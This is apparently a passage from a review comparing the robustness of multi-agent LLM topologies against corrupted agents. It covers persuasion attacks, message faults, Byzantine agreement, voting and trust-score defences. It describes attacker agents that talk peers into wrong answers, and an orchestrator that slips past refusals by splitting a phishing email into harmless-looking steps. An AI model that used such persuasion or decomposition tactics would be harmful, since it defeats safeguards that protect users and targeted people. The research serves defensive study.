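Each formula begins with 1/N because the attacker is one of the N agents in the average. The remaining term is the attacker's effect on the other agents. A hub attacker moves each of the N − 1 leaves by ψ. In a fully connected group, each sound agent receives messages from the attacker but also from sound peers, and the denominator accounts for the attacker's influence that those peers pass on. A leaf attacker must first move the hub, and the other N − 2 leaves then adopt only a fraction ψ of the hub's shift.

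Trust doesn't appear in the hub's formula because it determines how an agent divides its attention among its neighbours, and a leaf's only neighbour is the hub. The hub's formula is therefore the formula for the fully connected group with w = 1. A leaf can protect itself from a corrupted hub only by being less susceptible to all outside opinions.

In an example with six agents, ψ = 0.5 and trust is equal, so an agent with five neighbours gives each a weight of 0.2. The attacker is at 1 and the others start at 0.

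| Attacker's position | Where the sound agents settle | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | All five at 0.5 | (1 + 5 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.58 |
| Fully connected | All five at 0.167 | (1 + 5 × 0.167) / 6 = 0.31 |
| Leaf | Hub at 0.125, other four at 0.0625 | (1 + 0.125 + 4 × 0.0625) / 6 = 0.23 |

The attacker's opinion makes up 0.17 of the share in every row, which makes the positions look more alike than they are. The average among the uncorrupted agents alone is 0.5 with a corrupted hub, 0.17 in the fully connected group and 0.075 with a corrupted leaf.

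The gap widens as the group grows. With 100 agents, the same ψ and equal trust, the hub's share is still 0.505, but an attacker's share in a fully connected group falls to 0.02 and a leaf's falls to 0.013.

### When the attacker takes over

Abedini and colleagues say that an attacker has taken over when its share exceeds one half, so that its opinion outweighs those of all the other agents together. Each formula then gives a condition:

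| Attacker's position | Condition for a takeover | Six agents, ψ = 0.5, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | ψ > (N − 2) / (2(N − 1)) | Needs ψ above 0.4: takes over |
| Fully connected | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ) | Needs w above 0.67: fails |
| Leaf | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / (2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²) | Needs w above 1.5: impossible |

Trust can't exceed 1, so the leaf attacker fails at any level of trust. Even if the hub listened only to the attacker, the hub would settle at 0.5 and the other leaves at 0.25, giving the attacker a share of 0.42. The leaf attacker could succeed if agents yielded more easily. With equal trust, an attacker in the fully connected group takes over once ψ exceeds about 0.77, and a leaf attacker takes over once ψ exceeds about 0.87.

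Adding uncorrupted agents does little to protect a group from a corrupted hub. The leaf susceptibility that the hub needs to take over is 0.4 in a group of six and approaches 0.5 as the group grows. A corrupted hub therefore takes over a group of any size if the leaves give more weight to others than to their own first opinions.

### Six language models under attack

To test these predictions, Abedini and colleagues used 100 questions from each of two collections. Each question had five possible answers. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions, such as what a jogger might hope to achieve in the long term (being healthy). ToolBench contains requests to a software assistant, and the agents had to choose the most suitable tool from a list of names.

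Each agent first answered alone. The agents then exchanged arguments with their neighbours for ten rounds, restating their probabilities after each. The attacker received a randomly chosen wrong answer to defend as its own view. Its instructions were to persuade 60% of its peers and to argue harder whenever they resisted.

The uncorrupted agents had low or medium persuasiveness and medium or high agreeableness, in all four combinations. The paper's results table labels the second trait "stubbornness", but it gives the highly stubborn attacker a low value for that trait, so the label must mean agreeableness.

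Abedini and colleagues define attack success more narrowly than the share of runs in which an attack works. They take only questions that all the sound agents answer correctly at the end of a discussion without an attacker. On these, they count how many of the sound agents' answers change from right to wrong by round ten of a discussion with one. Averaged over both collections and all four combinations of traits, the rates were:

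| Language model | Hub | Fully connected | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The positions rank in the same order for all six language models, which strongly supports the prediction. The best evidence against a central agent comes from GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B. They resisted the attacker almost completely when it was in either of the other two positions, but more than half of their answers went wrong when it was at the hub.

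The averages probably overstate the danger for ordinary agents, because half of the runs used highly agreeable agents, which were prompted to change their opinion in at least 80% of rounds. With medium agreeableness, attack success was 0.51 at the hub, 0.27 in the fully connected group and 0.17 on a leaf. These rates are lower than the averages but rank in the same order. Agreeableness made the most difference for GPT-OSS-120B on CommonsenseQA. Among agents of medium persuasiveness, reducing agreeableness from high to medium cut the hub attacker's success from 0.99 to 0.15.

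One result contradicts the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which more susceptible agents always give the attacker more influence. With both GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, an attacker that was not at the hub converted highly agreeable agents less often than moderately agreeable ones. In the fully connected group, the rates for GPT-5 mini were about 3% for highly agreeable agents and 16% for moderately agreeable ones. The highly agreeable agents may have yielded instead to their four sound peers, who usually had the right answer.

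Abedini and colleagues also varied the group size from four to eight agents. Larger groups generally resisted better, but the improvement was smaller when the attacker occupied the hub position, as the formulas predict.

In one ToolBench run with Gemini 3 Flash, the attacker was a leaf. The task was to send a text message and check a messaging account's balance, and the right tool was "SMS_v2". All five uncorrupted agents chose it at first. The attacker argued that this name was a trap and that "petFood" was the internal name of the real messaging tool. The hub accepted the claim in the first round, the other four leaves followed in the second, and the group kept the wrong answer to the end.

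The agents in that run saw only the tools' names, not their descriptions, so none of them could look up what "petFood" did. With the descriptions, they might have seen immediately that the attacker's claim was false. Their prompt also instructed them to be guided by the most persuasive arguments.

### How well the equation describes the agents

Abedini and colleagues measure the fit with R², which is 1 when an equation reproduces the data perfectly and 0 when it does no better than the data's average. The Friedkin-Johnsen equation had an R² between 0.85 and 0.98 when fitted to whole discussions, depending on the language model and the questions. When they fitted it only to rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97. Ministral 3 14B had the poorest fit in both tests.

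These values are high partly because opinions often hardly change in the late rounds, which makes them easy to predict. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, used a harder test, measuring how well the equation predicts the change from one round to the next. Three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms over five rounds, with each agent hearing from one other. For three openly available language models, R² was between 0.30 and 0.37 on the discussions used for fitting, but only between 0.04 and 0.12 on discussions held back for testing.

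Pokharel and Dantu also found opinions that the equation can't produce. Because the equation averages opinions, it can never take the group outside the range it started with. But in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, some agent's confidence in the right diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value. Pokharel and Dantu propose that the agent's opinion keeps being pulled toward a hidden belief that differs from the opinion it first stated. Accounting for this belief clearly improved predictions on new discussions for Llama, but not for the other two language models.

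Their groups contained no attacker and used different language models, so the results don't overturn the finding about the hub, but they do suggest treating the three shares as approximations.

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute as the attack study, fitted the equation closely to fully connected groups of five agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen models. But the fitted values of stubbornness and trust changed from one question to the next, so a designer can't measure a language model's ψ once and use it to predict every later attack.

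Bause and colleagues also found that the agents agreed more often than the equation predicts for stubborn agents. Within each group, the stubborn agents gained the most influence, and confident agents tended to be more stubborn whether or not they were right. An attacker can have both advantages by sounding certain and never giving way.

### Share of opinion and attack success

The shares in the six-agent example, 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23, are close to the measured success rates of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.24 only by coincidence. The example uses convenient, unmeasured values of ψ and trust, and the success rates are averages over language models that differ widely.

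The attacker's share also changes gradually, whereas attack success depends on agents' answers, which change only when the false option becomes more probable than the right one. Suppose each sound agent in the example starts with a probability of 0.7 for the right answer and 0.1 for the false one. With a corrupted hub, the leaves settle at 0.35 for the right answer and 0.55 for the false one, so all five switch and attack success is 100%. In the fully connected group, the sound agents settle at 0.58 and 0.25, so none switch and attack success is zero, even though the attacker's share is 0.31.

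Neither quantity necessarily matches the damage to a system's final output, which also depends on the aggregation rule. If the hub's answer counts as the group's answer, a corrupted leaf must change the hub's answer to do damage, and in the example it moves the hub only to 0.125.

### Adjusting how much the agents trust each other

The influence of an attacker outside the hub depends on how much the other agents trust it, so Abedini and colleagues tested a defence that lowers that trust. The system's owner grades the agents on questions whose answers the owner knows and writes a trust score beside each message. The agents are told to follow the peers with the highest scores, even against a majority.

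In the warm-up version, the owner grades ten questions in advance and then freezes the scores. Each score is the square of the agent's accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right receives 0.64. In the version with occasional updates, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner adjusts the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. Attack success, averaged over the three positions, was:

| Condition | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
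|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Occasional updates | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Warm-up, attacker answers it correctly | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Warm-up and updates, same attacker | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The warm-up worked well against an attacker that gave wrong answers from the start. Occasional updates helped four of the five language models but made MiniMax-M2.5 more vulnerable. An attacker that answered the warm-up correctly and gave wrong answers afterwards did more harm than it would have without the defence, because the other agents now had instructions to follow it. Combining the warm-up with updates repaired most of this damage, bringing the average across the five language models to 0.22, the same as with no defence. Abedini and colleagues describe this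 attacker as a worst case, since the attack depends on knowing which questions belong to the warm-up.

The defence must also have worked at the hub, although the hub's share does not depend on trust. In the comparable runs with GPT-5 mini and no defence, a hub attacker had a success rate of 0.39. With the defence, the average over three positions was 0.02, so the rate at the hub was at most about 0.07. A low score beside the hub's message probably lowers the leaf's susceptibility ψ in the equation by making the leaf more likely to keep its own answer.

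This protection relies on an owner that knows some of the right answers and controls every score. Even a fully connected group therefore has a central authority, and an attacker who controlled that authority could decide which agents the others trust.

### Debating an answer and dividing the work

All six agents in this experiment answer the same question. Each forms an answer before it hears from the hub, and the hub can compare the five answers it receives. An orchestrator instead hands out different parts of a task. It also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop, as *InconLens* (2026) describes.

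A corrupted orchestrator that divides a task among workers could do more harm than a corrupted hub in a debate. A worker that receives only its own part has no initial answer to the whole task that it could defend. The orchestrator can also withhold information or assign a harmful subtask. The experiment does not measure these effects.

A corrupted worker may also do more harm when it has a task of its own, because no other agent has done that work. In *HARP* (2026), a single specialist that understated a risk could mislead a whole system, because the other agents treated its rating as evidence. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested a strong language model, Claude Opus 5, that delegated reading to a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. A forged note in the documents misled Haiku on 22 of 180 facts when it worked alone, and misled the combined system on 20. The combined system's error rate was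 10.6 percentage points higher than when Opus 5 did the reading itself. The low success of a leaf attacker in a debate therefore may not extend to a worker with its own task.

### A star with a corrupted leaf

Abedini and colleagues conclude that the star, the usual form of an orchestrator-led system, has a smaller safety margin than a fully connected group. This is true if the attacker can reach the hub. But when the attacker controlled a leaf in their tests, the star did better with all six language models than the fully connected group did.

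Both results arise because every message in a star passes through the hub. A corrupted hub reaches all the leaves with no competing messages, while a corrupted leaf reaches the others only if it first persuades a sound hub that also receives messages from four sound leaves. The star's advantage when a leaf is corrupted is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding for a sound judge above a corrupted debater. Whether a star is safer than a flat group therefore depends partly on whether an attacker can choose which agent to corrupt.

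## The case that flat systems are the most resilient

In a flat system, information doesn't have to pass through one central agent, which can protect the system in two ways. If evidence reaches the deciding agent by more than one route, losing one message may not matter. If the agents vote on the answer, the uncorrupted members can outvote a corrupted one. The best evidence that a second route helps comes from experiments in which Zhou and colleagues damaged messages between agents. Their flat system still completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for a chain and 3.2% for a hierarchical system.

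### Damaging the messages in three workflows

Zhou and colleagues used 100 tasks from five collections. Three are set on simulated websites: an online shop, a shop's administration pages (called Admin) and a discussion forum. The other two are SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software projects, and TheAgentCompany, which imitates office work.

The agents worked in one of three arrangements:

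- In the chain, a planner sends a request to a worker. The worker gathers evidence and sends it to a verifier, which reports to the agent that makes the final decision.
- The flat system is the same chain with one extra link, through which the worker also sends its evidence straight to the deciding agent.
- In the hierarchical system, a supervisor gives the task to the worker, receives the evidence, verifies it and decides.

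Each arrangement ran on three language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each fault affected either the request to the worker, the observation that a website or tool returns, or the evidence handoff, when the worker sends its findings onward. In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues either deleted the request or applied one of five faults to the handoff: deletion, delay, partial removal, changed meaning or outdated content. They planned 16,200 faulty runs, and 15,882 of them got far enough for the fault to take effect.

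This choice of faults strongly affects the overall success rates, because five of the six kinds struck the handoff, the only point where the extra link helps. When the handoff message disappeared, the flat system's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the chain's and 66.6 points higher than the hierarchical system's. When the message's meaning changed, the advantages were 42.3 and 41.3 points. When the fault struck a request or an observation, the three systems differed by no more than 0.7 points. The extra link starts at the worker, so it has nothing to carry until the worker has found the evidence. An experiment with more faults at the earlier points would have shown a smaller overall advantage for the flat system.

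### Lost messages on the administration pages

The pattern is clearest in the Admin tasks. The table gives success rates in percent after one message was lost. It includes only tasks that the agents completed when no message was lost.

| Model | Arrangement | Request lost | Observation lost | Handoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Chain | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| | Hierarchical | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
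| | Flat | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Chain | 72.4 | 75.9 | 0.0 |
| | Hierarchical | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| | Flat | 75.0 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Chain | 56.2 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| | Hierarchical | 55.1 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| | Flat | 55.1 | 34.7 | 100.0 |

All three arrangements often recovered from a lost observation, because the worker was still browsing and could look again. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 such DeepSeek runs in the chain and hierarchical systems. In 82, the worker later received another table from the website, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

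The worker had finished browsing by the time of the handoff. In the 110 matching runs with a lost handoff, no agent used a tool again, so the evidence was gone except in the flat system, where a copy had already been sent by another route.

On the forum, SWE-bench and TheAgentCompany, the agents could not look again later, so a lost request or observation made every run fail, whatever the arrangement. After a lost handoff, the flat system succeeded in 92.7% to 100% of forum runs, 78.9% to 100% of SWE-bench runs and 42.9% to 100% of TheAgentCompany runs, depending on the model. On the online shop, its success rate after a lost handoff never exceeded 53.3%.

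### Changing the arrangement or changing the model

Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the arrangement with changing the model, using 1,408 faulty cases run in all nine combinations of the two. Switching to the flat system turned between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures into successes. Switching the model did so for only 0.2% to 4.5%, and the runs it turned around were almost entirely different from those that succeeded after the switch to the flat system.

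This is probably because even a good model can't use evidence it never receives. A stronger model might notice the gap and ask for the evidence again, but only if the arrangement lets it contact the worker. None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the comparison doesn't show how much a leading model would help.

The flat system failed less often than the chain, but a larger share of its failures were silent, meaning that the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble and then ended badly. In one matched set of runs, the chain failed 94.6% of the time and the flat system 32.1%. The flat system's extra link hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of the chain's runs and 16.6% of the flat system's. Silent failures therefore made up 18.6% of the chain's failures and 51.6% of the flat system's. Nearly all of the flat system's silent failures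 came from messages with missing or altered content, which the receiving agent could still read and use.

### The same falsehood on both routes

The main limitation of this result is that the faults affected only messages, never the worker itself. The extra link carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault. A corrupted worker would send the same false information by both routes, and the second copy would seem to confirm the first. The 53.0% therefore measures resilience to faulty communication, not to a corrupted worker.

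A smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to that case, because in one condition the fault reached every route. They also tested a protection that resends lost messages, checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it is not. Each figure is the number of successes in 18 runs:

| Evidence corrupted | Chain | Protected chain | Flat | Protected flat |
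|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first handoff only | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| At the handoff and in later deliveries | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| On every route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the fault occurred only once, a chain with a good check did as well as a flat system. The flat system's second route still helped when the resent messages were also corrupted. Neither the second route nor the check helped when no route carried sound evidence.

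The flat system sometimes failed even though its second route carried a complete copy. On SWE-bench, removing part of the handoff message made it fail in every run, while changing the message's meaning made it fail in only 3.1%. On the online shop, removing part of the message made it fail in 53.0% of runs, and changing the meaning made it fail in 99.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how each task uses the evidence. On some tasks, a correct answer counts as a failure if the required evidence doesn't support it.

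Zhou and colleagues point out that forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence only repeats the error, while fetching the evidence independently gives a fresh observation. To protect against a corrupted worker, a system would therefore need a second worker that does the job itself. If several agents each do the whole task, the system also needs a way to choose among their answers, and the simplest is a vote.

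### Outvoting a corrupted member

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question without discussing it. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right when at least three agents are right:

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- All five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

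The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which agents are right. The total is 0.942, so the group is right 94.2% of the time, compared with 80% for a single agent.

Now suppose one member is corrupted and always votes for the wrong answer. At least three of the four sound agents must then be right:

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 + 0.4096 = 0.819

The corrupted member lowers the group's accuracy by about 12 points, to 81.9%, which is still slightly better than one sound agent alone. With two corrupted members, all three sound agents must be right for the group to be right, and accuracy falls to 51.2%. Larger groups withstand one corrupted member better. A group of seven is right 96.7% of the time when all its members are sound and 90.1% of the time when one is corrupted.

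A vote also works without a leader. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, objects to relying on a leader to reach agreement. Several malicious leaders in a row force the group to keep starting new rounds, which takes a long time because language models are slow. In Jo's alternative, workers all answer at the same time, and separate evaluators independently score and rank the answers.

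### Why copies of one model are not independent voters

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all five voters are always right or wrong together, so the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. Corrupting one member doesn't lower that accuracy, because the other four outvote it whenever they are right. The group looks resilient only because voting had added no accuracy for the corrupted member to remove.

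*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* gives a formula for intermediate cases.

 For N voters that are each right with probability p, this 2026 paper puts the variance of the share of right votes at:

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between voters, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The second factor is how much correlation inflates the variance, so N correlated voters are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five voters are worth about 1.7 independent voters, and no group, however large, is worth more than two.

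Repeated runs of one model can be strongly correlated. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models stood in for individual voters, with five runs for each voter. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Five runs were not measurably better than one for the group of voters that the models represented worst.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do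 Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Sharing a model is more dangerous if the agents talk before they vote, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others. An attacker who controls only one agent could then corrupt several votes. In the fully connected groups that Abedini and colleagues tested, the attacker's average success rate was 0.33.

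### How many traitors a group can tolerate

The voting example also assumes that everyone sees the same five votes. If the agents collect the votes by exchanging messages, a corrupted member can tell some peers "yes" and others "no". Computer scientists call a member that may behave in any way at all, including this one, Byzantine, or a traitor. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked out how many traitors a group can tolerate. As Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the result, a fully connected group of N agents with B traitors has a procedure that guarantees agreement if and only if:

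N ≥ 3B + 1

The group therefore needs more than three times as many members as traitors, which means four agents for one traitor and seven for two.

Three agents are too few to tolerate one traitor. Suppose C is the traitor and tells A "yes" and B "no". B truthfully tells A that C said "no". A can't tell which of them is the traitor, because it would have received the same messages if C were honest and B were lying. With a fourth agent, A gets another report and can go with the majority.

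The strongest theoretical argument for a flat system comes from a second condition, which applies when some agents have no direct link. The number of traitors, B, must be less than κ/2, where κ is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Removing one agent can split a chain or a star, so κ is 1 and neither can guarantee agreement with even one traitor. A fully connected group of five has κ = 4 and can tolerate one traitor.

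The guarantee assumes that the agents work in synchronised rounds, that messages arrive intact, and that each receiver knows who sent them. It also assumes that the sound agents follow a fixed procedure exactly and that the number of traitors has a known limit. The guarantee covers only agreement, so agents that share a mistake can still agree on a wrong answer.

Language-model agents violate some of these assumptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that their outputs vary at random, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and the number of corrupted agents can grow as an attack spreads.

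### Language models that fail to agree

Anand and Pappas tested whether agents reach agreement when the bound allows it. Fifteen sound agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, had to settle on the same whole number between 0 and 50. Adding two traitors made a group of 17, far above the bound's minimum of seven, but in one set of ten trials the sound agents agreed only once. Without traitors, they agreed in seven of ten.

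Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removes the highest and lowest proposals before each agent sees them, as many from each end as there are traitors. With the filter, the agents agreed in all ten trials. The bound guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and ordinary prompting did not make the agents follow one. The traitors' extreme numbers were easy to filter out, however, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a traitor proposing more ordinary numbers could evade the filter.

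*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies the same idea to written answers. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards the lowest-scoring ones and revises its own answer using the rest. This requires a well-connected network. An agent in a one-way chain receives only one other agent's answer, so if it discards that answer, it has nothing left to compare with its own.

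Larger models also struggled to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had fully connected groups of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B agents play a similar number game. Even without traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and groups of sixteen did worse than groups of four. With the larger model, merely mentioning that traitors might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

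When Berdoz and colleagues added corrupted agents, the groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a corrupted value. Running out of time is a problem for flat systems whose agents must talk until they agree. It matters less for a simple majority vote, which produces a result even if some agents never change their answers.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that language-model agents can exceed the classical bound, because groups of seven often performed well with six "malicious" members. But these members were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, rather than traitors, so the result does not contradict the bound.

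The experiment offers some support for dense links. After discussion, the agents' average accuracy on mathematics was 81% in the fully connected group and 69% in the chain. On a safety test, the figures were 74% and 46%. A star with the stronger model at its hub did better than both, with 87% on mathematics and 94% on safety. Each test had only ten questions, so these differences are weak evidence.

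### The objection that dense links spread falsehood

More links also give a corrupted member more agents to mislead. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NetSafe*, made this objection early, concluding that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. They tested groups of six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, with one attacker that defended a wrong answer through ten rounds. The table gives the average accuracy of the five sound agents in the first and last rounds, in percent, from the peer-reviewed version by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025):

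| Arrangement | Facts | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Ring | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Tree | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Fully connected | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

In the best-known result, the star system's score on facts fell from 95.03 to 66.80, a relative loss of 29.7%. In one example, a fully connected group with two attackers had to judge whether the first law of thermodynamics states that energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker argued that the statement was false because it left out the transformation of energy. By the fourth round, an uncorrupted agent had accepted this argument, and it kept the wrong answer to the end.

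The table only partly supports the conclusion about dense links. The fully connected group has the most links, but of the five it came first only on mathematics, with second place on facts and third on commonsense. The tree has as few links as the chain, yet it lost twice as many points on facts.

The attacker's position may explain these results better. The centrality figures that Yu and colleagues report are consistent with the attacker being at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. Their figures for the star also fit a network whose leaves are linked in a ring, so it was probably not a pure star. The comparison therefore changes both the number of links and the attacker's position, so it can't separate their effects.

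The kind of falsehood mattered too. When the attacker defended social stereotypes, the uncorrupted agents in every arrangement ended with an accuracy of at least 99.8%. In the fully connected group, they also partly corrected the attacker, whose accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8%. But dense links became a serious weakness when there were many attackers. The fully connected group's accuracy on mathematics fell from 89% with no attackers to 44% with five.

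Later studies support part of the objection. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), false claims spread least in rings, more in fully connected networks, and most in networks with a few highly connected hubs. Abedini and colleagues likewise found that an attacker does the most harm at a hub. Hagag and colleagues tested groups of agents against malicious users and found that the fully connected group was the safest in a web-browsing test but less safe than the star in a test of general computer use.

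### Systems with no leader and no second opinion

A system without a leader can still lack a second route or a vote. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws and Lazou, 2026) examines systems in which each agent does part of a task and delegates the rest to a peer. No agent is in charge or sees the whole task. A single malicious agent could cause up to 100% of tasks to fail, and in other attacks it multiplied the use of computing resources or extracted details of earlier tasks from uncorrupted agents.

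Such a system has peers but works much like a chain, because each piece of work depends on the agent that receives it. Laws and Lazou propose defending it with a cryptographic record of every action and an auditor that examines the record to identify the malicious agent. The auditor provides a view of the whole task, which the system lacked because it had no leader.

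## The case that models, roles and checks matter more than topology

When researchers vary the language model, the division of work or the checks as well as the topology, no topology is safest in every case. Hagag and colleagues found that the riskiest topology changed with the model and the task. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) kept a chain with a corrupted coder but let later agents correct the coder's program. With their largest model, this cut the loss caused by the corrupted coder from 53.7 points to 0.6.

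### A malicious user and thirteen arrangements

Hagag and colleagues gave agent systems harmful tasks in three settings:

- Browser: 100 tasks on websites, such as sending an email that tricks someone into revealing confidential details.
- Desktop: 44 tasks on a general-purpose computer, such as producing personalised letters for a list of blackmail victims.
- Programs: 160 requests to write malicious software.

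The study compared 13 arrangements. One is a single agent working alone, six are stars that divide the work in different ways, one is a chain and one is a fully connected group. The other four are stars or fully connected groups whose agents can also read either their own earlier reasoning or everyone's actions and reasoning. All 13 ran on GPT-4o in every setting. Five other language models ran in the browser setting, but only two of these ran on the desktop and one on programs.

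Language models scored each task as one of four outcomes: a refusal before any work began, a refusal by an agent that had received part of the work, some harmful actions without the full result, or a completed harmful task. Two researchers checked the scores. In their last check, they sampled a tenth of the remaining logs and still disagreed with 7% of the scores, so differences of a few points mean little.

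### The riskiest topology changes with the model and the task

The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks each system completed. The three topologies use the same four specialists, and the star adds an orchestrator.

| Setting | Model | One agent | Star | Chain | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 9.0 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
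| | Llama 70B | 27.0 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Programs | GPT-4o | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Desktop | GPT-4o | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 4.5 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 6.8 |

In the browser, the star was clearly the riskiest topology for Qwen3-VL. The fully connected group was the riskiest for Llama 70B, but only by one task in 100. For GPT-4o, the ranking depended on the setting. The star was the riskiest of the three topologies in the browser but the safest on programs and on the desktop, where the chain did worst.

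Hagag and colleagues attribute the change to how much of the request each agent sees. In the fully connected browser group, every agent knows the whole goal and can refuse it. The programming chain runs from a designer to a coder, a reviewer and a tester, so a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents. That chain refused only 8.1% of the requests at the planning stage.

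GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful tasks in any browser arrangement and at most 1.2% on programs. But on the desktop it completed between 6.8% and 15.9%, depending on the arrangement, and 11.4% when it worked alone. Hagag and colleagues suggest that desktop work is harder to judge because it is hard to tell the purpose of individual clicks and keystrokes. The three models tested on the desktop differed by at most three tasks within any topology, so the choice of model mattered no more than the topology in that setting.

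### Dividing a harmful task into harmless steps

How a star divides its work can matter more than the choice between a star and another topology. On browser tasks with GPT-4o, an orchestrator with a single worker completed 3% to 5% of the harmful tasks, fewer than one agent working alone. An orchestrator directing two, three or four specialists completed 38%, 27% and 31%, respectively.

One task was to pose as a vendor and ask a manager for confidential project details. An agent working alone refused. In the star with four specialists, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, subject and text, and another to click "Send". Each specialist received only its own instruction, and the email went out without a refusal.

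The specialists' narrow view can't be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator saw the complete request. Even so, the share of tasks refused at the planning stage fell from 75% with a single agent to 40–45% with specialists. An agent told to choose the next specialist may pay less attention to whether the task is acceptable. Showing every agent the full history didn't help either. With shared memory, GPT-4o's browser star went from 31% to 33%, and Llama's went from 35% to 45%.

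The next table compares GPT-4o's lowest and highest percentages when Hagag and colleagues changed only how work was divided in a star, and when they changed only the topology.

| Setting | Six ways to divide the work in a star | Three topologies with the same specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 3.0 to 38.0 | 7.0 to 31.0 |
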